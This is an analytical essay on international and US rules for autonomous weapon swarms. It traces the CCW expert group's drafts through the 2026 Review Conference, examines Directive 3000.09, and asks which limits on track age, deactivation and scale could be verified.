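Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, states must repeat this review if a modification alters the weapon's function or effects, including when the weapon changes itself through machine learning.

A swarm can change without changes to its parts. If reviewers approve a swarm of ten drones and the army later launches 100 with the same software, the radio network may overload and lose more claims. The ICRC's test would require a new review because the effects have changed, but an army that checks only for new hardware or code would miss the need for one. The same is true when an army connects two approved swarms programmed to treat silence differently.

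Reviewers could avoid this problem by approving a configuration instead of a machine. They would specify the largest permitted number of drones, the software versions, the partner systems and the worst message loss under which the group had performed acceptably. Any configuration outside those limits would need another review. This would be slow, and testing can cover only a small share of the possible combinations, but commanders would at least know which combinations nobody had examined.

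### From the December draft to the final report

A December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), turned several of these duties into specific measures. Much of the draft changed before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July version. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair explains the changes he made on 3 September.

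| Subject | December 2025 draft | Development by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable effects | No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | July draft kept the ban; the final report also requires that use and expected effects can be understood |
| Number of engagements | One of several limits on the scale of an operation | Chair apparently moved the limits into a separate clause |
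| Changes to the mission | System cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without a human | "Material" became the term for such changes |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Still in the draft before the final week |
| Predictability and traceability | No such requirement, only testing so that people understand the system | July draft required both; Chair added explanations after objections |
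| Exchanges between machines | No rule | Definition covers components "operating together" |

The entry on engagements rests partly on inference. The Chair said he had split one measure in two to make its opening stand out. The clause on mission changes was third in December's list but fourth by the last evening, which suggests that he had split the clause before it, on effects and limits.

Traceability would help investigators most because it would let them reconstruct how a system reached its result. Some delegations objected that the terms in that paragraph had no agreed meaning in international humanitarian law. When the Chair presented the adopted report the following week at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he mentioned the requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's effects but did not mention traceability.

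By July the draft also no longer limited autonomous weapons to attacking military objects. The ICRC wanted a narrower version of this limit restored, covering only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These remain military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but welcomes its definition and its statement that compliance requires human control and judgement.

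### What neither text covers

The December draft calls for understandable interfaces between people and machines, but it has no rule on messages between machines. The Chair's summary of the final report does not mention one either. This gap affects almost every measure in the table.

Suppose two allied swarms, each limited to five engagements, begin to share targets. If they count as two systems, they may carry out ten engagements in total. If they count as one system because their components now operate together, someone has to decide whether the limit is still five and send the decision to both swarms.

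The clause on mission changes has a similar weakness. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. But if a message falsely labels an airliner as hostile, a drone searching for hostile aircraft may attack it without any change to the drone's parameters. Türkiye's delegate said that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised, including for self-protection. Under that reading, a swarm could return fire automatically, which is the behaviour most likely to start an unwanted exchange.

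Because the deactivation clause uses "and/or", a drone with no receiver would satisfy the December draft if it had a working self-destruct timer, although nobody could recall it. States accepted a stricter principle for some sea mines in the 1907 Hague convention, which banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. A similar rule for drones would require them to become harmless within a set time after the link failed.

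Some swarms may fall outside the final report. On the last evening, the Chair distinguished a category of targets, such as "rocket launchers", from a specific group that people have identified, such as one particular formation. A system that can choose targets within a category counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but a swarm that can only divide up targets people have already picked apparently does not. Such a swarm could still hit an ambulance because a correction arrived late. IHL would apply to that attack, but the report's additional measures would not.

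States could close much of this gap with a short clause requiring each weapon to reject any track older than a stated age, treat a cancelled target as forbidden until a person restores it, and connect only to systems it has been tested with. These rules would prevent some successful attacks, which is easier to accept on a road that civilians use than in a battle between warships.

### The Review Conference

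The final report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian, describes a proposal by 50 states for 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

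Løvold, a critic of the outcome, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second deleted. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

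At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate argued that IHL already applies fully to these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Supporters of a treaty replied that states had not designed existing law for automated targeting. Austria's delegate warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law, and said another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

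Russia is right that existing law applies, but leaving the details to each state creates a problem when weapons communicate. One army could reasonably let its munitions act on a track up to five seconds old, and another could allow 60 seconds. If the two armies share tracks, that difference becomes a danger that neither can remove alone. This is a good argument for common rules, though not necessarily for a treaty, since allies could agree on a time limit themselves and a treaty copied from the December draft would not have contained one.

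### The American directive

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

The 2023 version of the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Testers must also look for unexpected emergent behaviour, and test again after significant changes. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials must decide how much testing is enough.

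The Pentagon's clearest rule on communications concerns semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If jamming or another problem weakens or cuts the link, such a weapon must not select new targets by itself. A drone of this kind could continue towards the ammunition truck that its operator had marked, but could not switch to a similar truck nearby. The rule does not cover weapons that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous from the start, which may keep choosing targets without a link, within their set limits.

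The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian damage beyond what the law, their orders and their intentions allow. Designers must reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could cause one. The directive lists communication failures, jamming and false signals as possible causes, so it covers the late cancellation in the ambulance case better than the December draft does. It also requires controls that trained operators can understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

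Under the US directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The directive is a policy that binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. Still, it weakens the claim that detailed rules on degraded communications are impractical, because the United States has imposed one on itself.

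### Which rules could anyone check?

Physical limits are the easiest to check. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and an inspector can open one and count the submunitions. The number of bombs a drone carries similarly limits how many it can drop. Investigators can also establish from wreckage that a drone had no receiver, as they did in Ukraine, but finding a receiver would not show that a recall would have worked.

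Limits on area and time are harder to check from outside. Observers can record where a bomb fell, but only the army that launched the drone knows where it was supposed to stop. Rules about mission changes are even harder to check, because they depend on software that an army can alter after an inspection. Human judgement leaves almost no physical trace, though an army can test for it in exercises.

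A limit on the age of tracks would be unusually easy to test. Engineers could give a munition a target on a test range, withhold further track updates, and see whether it broke off its attack after the stated number of seconds. They could repeat the test with a cancellation that reached only some of the munitions. Allies could watch without seeing source code. An enemy could not rely on the result, since a later software update might change the limit, but allies could make the test a condition of sharing tracks and repeat it after every software update.
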